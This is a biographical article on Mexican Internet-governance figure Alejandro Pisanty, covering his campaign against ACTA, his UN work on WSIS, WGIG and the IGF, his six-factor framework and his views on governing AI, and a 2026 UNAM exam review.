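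On 5 October 2010 the Senate voted unanimously to set up a cross-party group on ACTA, hold public consultations, and ask the government to suspend negotiations in the meantime. Pisanty (2010) reported the vote a few minutes later in *ACTA did not fare well today*. Some senators had wanted Mexico to withdraw at once, while Pisanty had called for a moratorium. NDN reported that the Senate had demanded withdrawal, but Pisanty was following the session and his account is more detailed. He claimed only "a small participation" in the result, through the chapter's regular contact with Castellón's committee.

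When the senators' group held a session for citizens early in 2011, Pisanty was the first speaker, according to Global Voices' *Mexico* (2011). In June the Permanent Commission, a smaller body of deputies and senators that acts while Congress is in recess, urged the president not to sign ACTA, as the text that Geraldine Juarez published at the time shows. The president could ignore the request. Press reports such as Intellectual Property Watch's *Mexican Senate Urges Rejection Of ACTA* (2011) attributed it to the Senate, and Pisanty's slides describe a resolution "backed by full Congress". In July the senators' group also argued for rejection, because ACTA would conflict with rights in the constitution, as Techdirt's *Mexican Senate Calls On President To Reject ACTA* (2011) reported.

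Runnegar (2011), an Internet Society staff member, gave the chapter much of the credit. *Follow up note re ACTA* says that Pisanty and other members played "a very important role" by informing the Senate about the treaty's effects on the Internet. Haggart (2011), in *The Mexican vote against ACTA*, instead pointed to the telecommunications companies, a powerful interest group, and to the argument that strict copyright would hold back the country's development. Senators from both the left and the governing party had spoken in favour of access to broadband or to knowledge. The two explanations are compatible, since the companies and the chapter could both have given senators reasons to oppose the treaty.

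Calderón's government signed ACTA anyway, through its ambassador in Japan, Claude Heller, on 11 July 2012, days after a presidential election and a week after the European Parliament had rejected the treaty. The head of Mexico's industrial property institute said the aim was to punish commercial piracy, not private users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mexico signs anti-piracy treaty, setting up battle with activists* (2012). In an interview published the day before Heller signed, León Felipe Sánchez said the European vote was the last nail in ACTA's coffin in Mexico (Ermert, 2012, *EU Parliament ACTA Rejection Last Nail In ACTA Coffin For Mexico?*).

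Sánchez was wrong about the signature but right about ratification, which was up to the Senate. On 18 July Congress asked the incoming president, Enrique Peña Nieto, to nullify the signature. According to Global Voices' *Mexico* (2012), the Senate cited objections from the data protection institute, the telecommunications regulator, the Mexican Internet Association and the press freedom group Article 19. ISOC Mexico is not on that list, so by then the chapter was at most one of several objectors. Mexico never ratified ACTA, and the treaty has not received the six ratifications it needs to take effect.

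In his slides, Pisanty also mentions a campaign against a levy on equipment that can copy protected works, including computers. The Hall of Fame counts the campaign among his successes.

### The summit and the working group

At the United Nations, Pisanty dealt with how much say governments should have over the Internet, a question close to his work at ICANN. By his own account, he was a delegate to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, and to its preparatory conferences. Many governments objected that ICANN answered to a single government through its contract. They could not settle this in Geneva and asked the Secretary-General to set up a working group.

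Kofi Annan appointed Pisanty to the Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG) in 2004. It had 40 members from governments, business and civil society, and it reported in mid-2005. Its working definition, still in use, describes Internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society, each in its own role, in developing and applying shared principles, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the Internet evolves and how people use it. The definition gives no group sole authority. It also covers much more than names and addresses, so spam, cybercrime and the cost of international connections became matters of Internet governance.

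The members could not agree on oversight and offered four models:

| Model | Who would oversee the Internet's names and addresses |
|---|---|
| Global Internet Council | A new council of governments, which would take over the role of the US government |
| No new body | ICANN would continue, perhaps with a stronger committee of governments |
| International Internet Council | A new council led by governments, in which no single government would dominate |
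| Three new bodies | A policy council led by governments, a reformed ICANN under its oversight, and a forum for discussion |

Pisanty had a stake in the choice because he was vice-chairman of ICANN's board at the time, and three of the models would have put a new government-led body in charge of ICANN's field. The report does not attribute the models to individual members, so it does not show which one he preferred. The ICANN reform committee he chaired had rejected seats for governments on the board, which suggests he preferred the model without a new body.

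In Tunis, the governments left ICANN's position unchanged but adopted another of the group's proposals, a forum open to everyone. This became the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which makes no binding decisions.

### The forum and later UN debates

Pisanty then joined the advisory group that plans the forum's programme. He dates this to 2005 in his résumé, but it was probably 2006. The Tunis summit asked for the forum in November 2005, and the Secretary-General set up the advisory group the following year. Pisanty writes that Annan and his successor, Ban Ki-moon, renewed the appointment each year, but he gives no final year. He also ran workshops at the forum, wrote about its work on cybersecurity for a book published in 2010, and presented a paper on network neutrality at the 2014 meeting in Istanbul. He describes the IGF as "transforming" the way the world governs the Internet, which overstates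 its role because it only holds discussions.

His views on a larger role for governments are much clearer in a dispute from 2012. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, was revising the treaty that covers international telephone and data traffic, and some governments wanted it to include the Internet. On 11 December, during the treaty conference, ISOC Mexico sent the Mexican delegation comments on a draft. In *Comments on ITU WCIT Document 51-E*, Pisanty (2012) objected that the draft went far beyond what the ITU's Secretary-General had publicly promised, because it explicitly covered significant questions of Internet governance. He considered these outside the scope of such a treaty. Members of the chapter had contributed at short notice, and Pisanty took responsibility for the text.

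Ten years after the Tunis summit, the UN reviewed its results. Pisanty began his contribution to a mid-2015 consultation, *WSIS Consultation*, with a complaint about a "Summit Gap" between diplomats' discussions and the young people who were building things online. His example was the earthquake in Nepal that spring. Within hours, members of the Internet Society's chapter there had started to restore electricity and communications. They worked with local Internet providers, the Nepalese regulator and volunteers abroad in an online crisis room, and the group dissolved when it was no longer needed. He argued that summits and governments are centralised by definition, while technical people work every day and everywhere, and so need steady support.

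He also asked the UN to build on the Internet's basic design principles, such as openness, interoperability and the freedom to innovate without asking permission. He had worked on these principles in an IGF coalition in 2013. When another speaker called for action against hatred and incitement to violence, Pisanty replied that these begin in society, not on the Internet, and that policymakers should first work out whether a problem arises in the technical or the social "layer", and in which layer they can address it. This is a useful warning against technical remedies for social problems, but it helps less with problems that start in society and then grow because of how an online service works.

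### The awards of 2016 and 2021

LACNIC, the organisation that allocates Internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean, gave Pisanty its lifetime achievement award in 2016. The award was for helping to develop the Internet in the region, according to a biography that ICANN hosts.

The Internet Hall of Fame inducted Pisanty in December 2021, citing his work at UNAM, ICANN and the Internet Society, his lobbying, and his understanding of what developing countries need from the Internet. It said he influenced policy and directed funding "to keep millions online", but does not explain how it arrived at that number. Pisanty had been a trustee of the Internet Society, which presents the Hall of Fame. He also sat on the Hall of Fame's advisory board before and after his induction, from 2012 to 2014 and from 2022 to 2025.

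## How he came to comment on AI

Pisanty came to AI through Internet governance, and he worked out many of his views in an IGF group called the Dynamic Coalition on Core Internet Values. The coalition grew out of a workshop at the 2009 forum in Egypt and has held a session at every annual forum since 2010, according to its *Activity Report 2025*. Its members study the Internet's essential properties, including openness, decentralisation, interoperability (any machine on the network can communicate with any other) and the end-to-end principle, under which the network can carry data without identifying the application it is for. The coalition later added safety to the list.

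Pisanty explains the idea by subtraction. Without interoperability, for example, only a single vendor's network remains. He also uses subtraction to separate what people do online from what the Internet adds to it.

### The six factors

He calls this second framework 6F. Pisanty (2020) described it in an article about keeping the Internet open during the pandemic, and thanked Vint Cerf, the former chairman of ICANN's board, for helping to develop it. The method is to "remove the Internet" from an online problem, as Pisanty (2021), in *Principles and effects of the Internet*, put it in a set of slides. What remains is the underlying conduct, and the six factors describe how the Internet changes it. One of his examples is phishing, where the underlying conduct is fraud by impersonation:

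| Factor | What the Internet adds | In phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Mass scaling | An activity can grow from a few people to millions | A criminal who could once try about 50 victims a day can now reach vast numbers |
| Identity | People can act anonymously or pose as others | The criminal steals identities and hides his own |
| Transjurisdictional effects | Conduct crosses borders more easily than law enforcement does | The criminal works from beyond the reach of the victim's police |
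| Barrier lowering | Newcomers can enter a field cheaply | Almost anyone can start a phishing operation |
| Friction reduction | An action takes fewer steps | The victim clicks at once |
| Memory and forgetting | Records can last indefinitely or disappear | Old data helps the criminal, but his own mistakes may also stay on record |

The framework gives policymakers two tasks. In the 2020 article, Pisanty traced disinformation to political polarisation, gullibility and poor education, and the first task was for society to address these causes. The second was to slow the spread of disinformation, for instance with notices that make people pause before sharing, though he acknowledged that such notices had not stopped it. The framework therefore allows for changes to the technology as well as to conduct, although Pisanty has put more weight on conduct when discussing AI.

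AI appears in that article only as machine learning that helps companies filter harmful content. But Pisanty also asked whether the world should fight pandemics with one set of global rules or through decentralised cooperation, as on the Internet. He leaned towards cooperation, though he conceded that many Internet-governance processes are "notoriously slow, complex, and uncertain". He later took much the same position on AI.

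### One application at a time

On 29 August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, UNAM's Centre for Complexity Sciences and the Mexican Academy of Sciences held a panel on it. Rueda (2023) reports in *La AMC y el C3 inauguran CITA con un panel interdisciplinario* that Pisanty argued there that people should reach agreements on specific problems, as they had in Internet governance. He wanted to calm the "itch" to regulate everything, and suggested looking separately at medical devices, publishing, creative work and political propaganda, and extending each field's existing rules.

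Pedro Salazar, a legal scholar on the same panel, gave an example which suggests that extending a field's current practices to AI could also extend their faults. A program used in the United States to estimate whether offenders would reoffend had produced biased results. Salazar pointed out that AI learns from existing information and can therefore reproduce the biases of a penal system.

Pisanty had a partial answer by December 2024, when his coalition and another on network neutrality held a joint session at the IGF in Riyadh. He proposed using the existing liability rules for commercial products and for officials who make bad purchases. An official who buys a discriminatory system for distributing social security, he argued, is at fault in the same way as one who buys cars without airbags. The transcript, the IGF's *From Internet Openness to AI Openness* (2024), consists of uncorrected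 captions, but this argument is clear enough. His proposal would give governments a reason to test what they buy. It would do less for someone harmed by a system that no public body had purchased, who would have to rely on product liability.

His main warning in Riyadh was about the word "AI". Most people think of chatbots and image generators, but the term also covers weather forecasting and molecular modelling, which is close to his own training in theoretical chemistry. He worried that a country writing broad rules against chatbot misinformation might cut itself off from new ways to develop medicines. Cerf, who works for Google, agreed that the field is much wider than chatbots and also wanted regulators to start with particular applications and their risks.

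This is a good argument against badly drafted laws, but it does not show that a law on AI must be badly drafted. A legislature can limit a rule to chatbots or to high-risk uses. Pisanty's advice to define the subject first would help it do so.

Pisanty also applied the separation of conduct from technology to misinformation. He argued that people spread it long before AI, so policymakers should look at who creates it and why. This approach works less well for the false statements that chatbots produce by themselves, which Pisanty attributed to systems extrapolating beyond the data they were fitted to. Nobody has to intend such an error, so setting the technology aside leaves no human misconduct to regulate.

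Sandrine Elmi Hersi, who leads work on Internet openness at the French telecommunications regulator, had raised another problem of this kind earlier in the session. A search engine offers many links, while a chatbot often gives one answer, with unclear sources and few settings that users can change. She argued that open-Internet principles must therefore extend to AI. At the next forum she named three areas of work: more transparent models, a real choice of sources, and protection against discrimination by the companies that control access. Rules on users' conduct would not address her concerns about the design of the service and the power of its owner.

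Pisanty had spoken favourably of a French paper on "de-demonizing" AI. Wanda Muñoz, a human rights specialist he had recommended to the organisers, disagreed with him directly. She thought such language unhelpful because critics were responding to documented harms, which fell mostly on people who were already marginalised. She had worked on a study that consulted more than 200 people on five continents, and regulation was possibly their most common demand. Pisanty wanted governance to deal with real risks and not only "imaginary" ones, but he did not say which risks he considered imaginary.

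He wanted governments to pay for research and shared computing facilities, not just stay out of the way, and accused legislators who regulate AI without funding it of deceiving their citizens. He preferred "digital agency" to digital sovereignty, meaning that a country should build its abilities by working with others, even if it gives up some control. He also warned that other systems may go on depending on open-source software after its makers abandon it and the security fixes stop.

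According to the coalition's 2025 activity report, he wants to preserve openness and interoperability as they are extended to AI, without over-regulating the technology. That summary sounds more certain than he did in Riyadh, where he treated extending these values to AI as something to test.

### Why would the companies agree?

The two coalitions met again on 25 June 2025, at the IGF in Lillestrøm, Norway. Pisanty joined online and repeated that governments should define which AI they want to govern and check what existing rules cover. He added that they should decide on their goals, such as more competition or less discrimination, because this affects what kind of institution they need.

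He then asked why OpenAI, Google or Meta would agree to limit themselves, sit down with their customers and possible competitors, and help pay for the arrangement. His precedent was the domain name market, where companies agreed to work with civil society and technical experts because they feared strict competition rules from the US government. He had made the same comparison in Riyadh, suggesting that governments might have to scare AI companies with tougher regulation.

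Several people replied, according to the IGF's *Bridging Internet and AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025). Cerf suggested that liability would motivate companies, especially those offering medical or financial advice. A speaker from the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops Web standards, thought the companies also had a commercial motive, because they get training material from the Web and distribute their products through it, so they would suffer if websites stopped publishing.

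Andrew Campling, who works on Internet standards, would have started from social media rather than Internet governance. In his view, a few dominant social media companies had shown little interest in cooperating unless they benefited commercially, and they could draw out negotiations until any agreement was irrelevant. He preferred a legal duty of care towards users, together with the precautionary principle, which calls for action against serious risks before the evidence is complete.

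Yik Chan Chin, an academic in Beijing who works with the IGF's policy network on AI, was also more cautious than Pisanty. In Riyadh she had doubted whether the Internet's freedom to innovate without permission suited systems as complex and unpredictable as AI. She wanted global coordination on risk categories, liability and training data, though not identical laws. In Norway she was more hopeful than Campling, because governments and civil society were taking precautions earlier than they had with social media.

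### How far the ICANN comparison goes

ICANN's early history partly supports Pisanty's argument. Network Solutions accepted ICANN's authority, though the fee it received for each name gave it a reason besides fear of regulation. Most country registries, which had less to fear from American competition rules, held back. The threat of harder regulation seems to have worked best on companies that one government could regulate.

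AI companies can face a similar threat. The European Union has passed an AI law, and a company that wants European customers has reason to seek rules it can accept. The threat is weaker in the United States, where the three companies Pisanty named are based. In March 2026 he described the country as moving towards deregulation.

Pisanty made that remark on the coalition's mailing list. The discussion began with *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (Crépin-Leblond, 2026), a message forwarding an article by the Internet-policy analyst Charles Mok. Pisanty's first point in reply was that AI has no central point of control or coordination like the domain name system, "not yet at least!"

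The lack of a similar central list for AI considerably weakens his comparison with ICANN. A new top-level domain works for ordinary users only if it is in the root, the common list at the top of the domain name system, so ICANN can attach conditions to a place on that list and write them into contracts. An AI developer can offer a model from its own servers, or publish it for others to download and run. Fear might lead companies to negotiate, but they could leave later and still reach their customers.

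Funding is also harder to arrange because AI has no counterpart to ICANN's fee on domain names. Governments or companies would have to agree on another source. Pisanty complained that NETmundial, a 2014 conference on Internet governance, and its follow-up ten years later overlooked the question of who pays.

Christian de Larrinaga, another member of the list, compared using Internet-governance tools on AI to managing a wildflower meadow with a box of spanners. He saw energy, water and industrial capacity as the scarce resources in AI, and thought no single agency could share them out fairly. William Drake, a commentator at the Norway session, had similarly asked which parts of AI really require international coordination. Telephone networks had to connect with each other, so even governments that disagreed had a reason to cooperate.

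AI companies may have such a reason when it comes to exchanging information between AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. Cerf described common protocols for this, which could reduce misunderstandings between agents and help establish which one was responsible for an error. The Internet precedent fits better here because a company gains by following the same protocol as everyone else. The precedent does not help much with the safety of a model that works alone.

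### The tobacco sequence

In the same message, Pisanty turned from ICANN to the history of regulating tobacco and the environment. He expected rich and powerful companies to accept regulation only at one point in a longer sequence:

1. They deny that there is a problem.
2. They deny that it is important or widespread.
3. They deny responsibility and shift it to the people harmed.
4. They come to fear rules imposed from outside, and accept the "meekest" regulation possible to prevent them.
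5. They weaken the regulator.
6. They capture it, so that it serves the industry it is supposed to control.

Pisanty had already described the fourth step in his ICANN comparison. In the last two, he warned that an agreement made out of fear may not last once the fear has passed. He therefore wanted civil society and technical experts to act against companies that "circle the wagons", or unite to protect themselves. He was now closer to Campling's pessimism than he had been in Norway, although he still thought multistakeholder governance might solve some problems with AI.

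He offered the sequence as a general pattern and gave no examples of AI companies at each step. Companies may also skip steps or be at several at once. For example, a firm can admit that its product is risky while lobbying for a weak regulator.

When Hadia Elminiawi wrote that AI, unlike the Internet, was heavily regulated, Pisanty agreed only about Europe. He saw the United States and China treating AI as a matter of national security, while Japan and Singapore tried to balance rules with investment. He was harsher about Latin America and much of Africa, which he thought were far behind in producing widely used services but were making "half-baked" regulatory and legislative proposals. He recalled that technical experts had built much of Internet governance before many governments noticed it, which gave them time to test it. AI's developers do not have that time, because governments are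 already paying attention.

### The UN Dialogue and the Paris Call

In Riyadh, Pisanty called for a "federated approach" and saw no need for a UN agency for AI. The UN has since chosen something weaker, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others discuss the subject. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. His objection to an agency does not necessarily apply to the Dialogue, which resembles the IGF that he helped to plan. But according to the captions, he also rejected "the GDC", probably meaning the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for the Dialogue.

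Chin had asked people to give the UN process some trust and wait for its results. Drake was less hopeful because China and a large group of developing countries wanted binding commitments that he thought unrealistic. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, welcomed the Dialogue but urged that it remain inclusive, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Latin American and Caribbean civil-society groups and universities prepared a joint position for the Dialogue, *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026). The title describes the AI governance they want as "sovereign" as well as just and inclusive, and Pisanty had wanted to move away from that emphasis on sovereignty.

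His case against a UN agency is stronger than any case against a UN meeting, because an agency would need powers that the leading AI countries are unlikely to grant it. A meeting would require little of them and would let countries with no large AI company be heard. A federation of the most capable countries might not give them that chance.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, offers an early answer to his question about incentives. OpenAI signed it, but Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Some companies will evidently accept mild commitments that no central authority enforces.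 This is consistent with Pisanty's fourth step, but companies might also have signed because they wanted the alerts or cared about their reputation.

### The online admission exam

In the summer of 2026, Pisanty also worked on a practical problem at his university. UNAM had just held its undergraduate admission exam online for the first time, as Plá, Márquez Jiménez and colleagues (2026) note in a collection of essays on the affair. Before the exam, the newspaper El Cronista reported that it would use AI support and that more than 48,000 places were available. Afterwards, the university suspected that some applicants had received help.

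On 27 July the rector, Leonardo Lomelí Vanegas, set up a 16-member technical commission to review the exam. Its members included Pisanty, the current head of the university's computing services and the head of its AI council, according to Gaceta UNAM's *La Comisión Técnica formulará una recomendación* (2026). The commission recommended a second exam, held in person under human supervision, to decide admission. About 58,000 applicants were eligible, according to UNAM's *El examen de control se abre a alrededor de 58,000 aspirantes* (2026). They included applicants already told they had a place and others whose scores would have been enough for their course in at least one year since 2021.

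In September, the university decided to keep the admission exam in person for now, as the safest method, and to create a permanent body to coordinate admissions, according to Gaceta UNAM's *Informe final y primeras medidas* (2026). This solution fits Pisanty's preference for solving specific problems with existing tools, but UNAM credited the recommendation to the whole commission and did not attribute any part of it to him.
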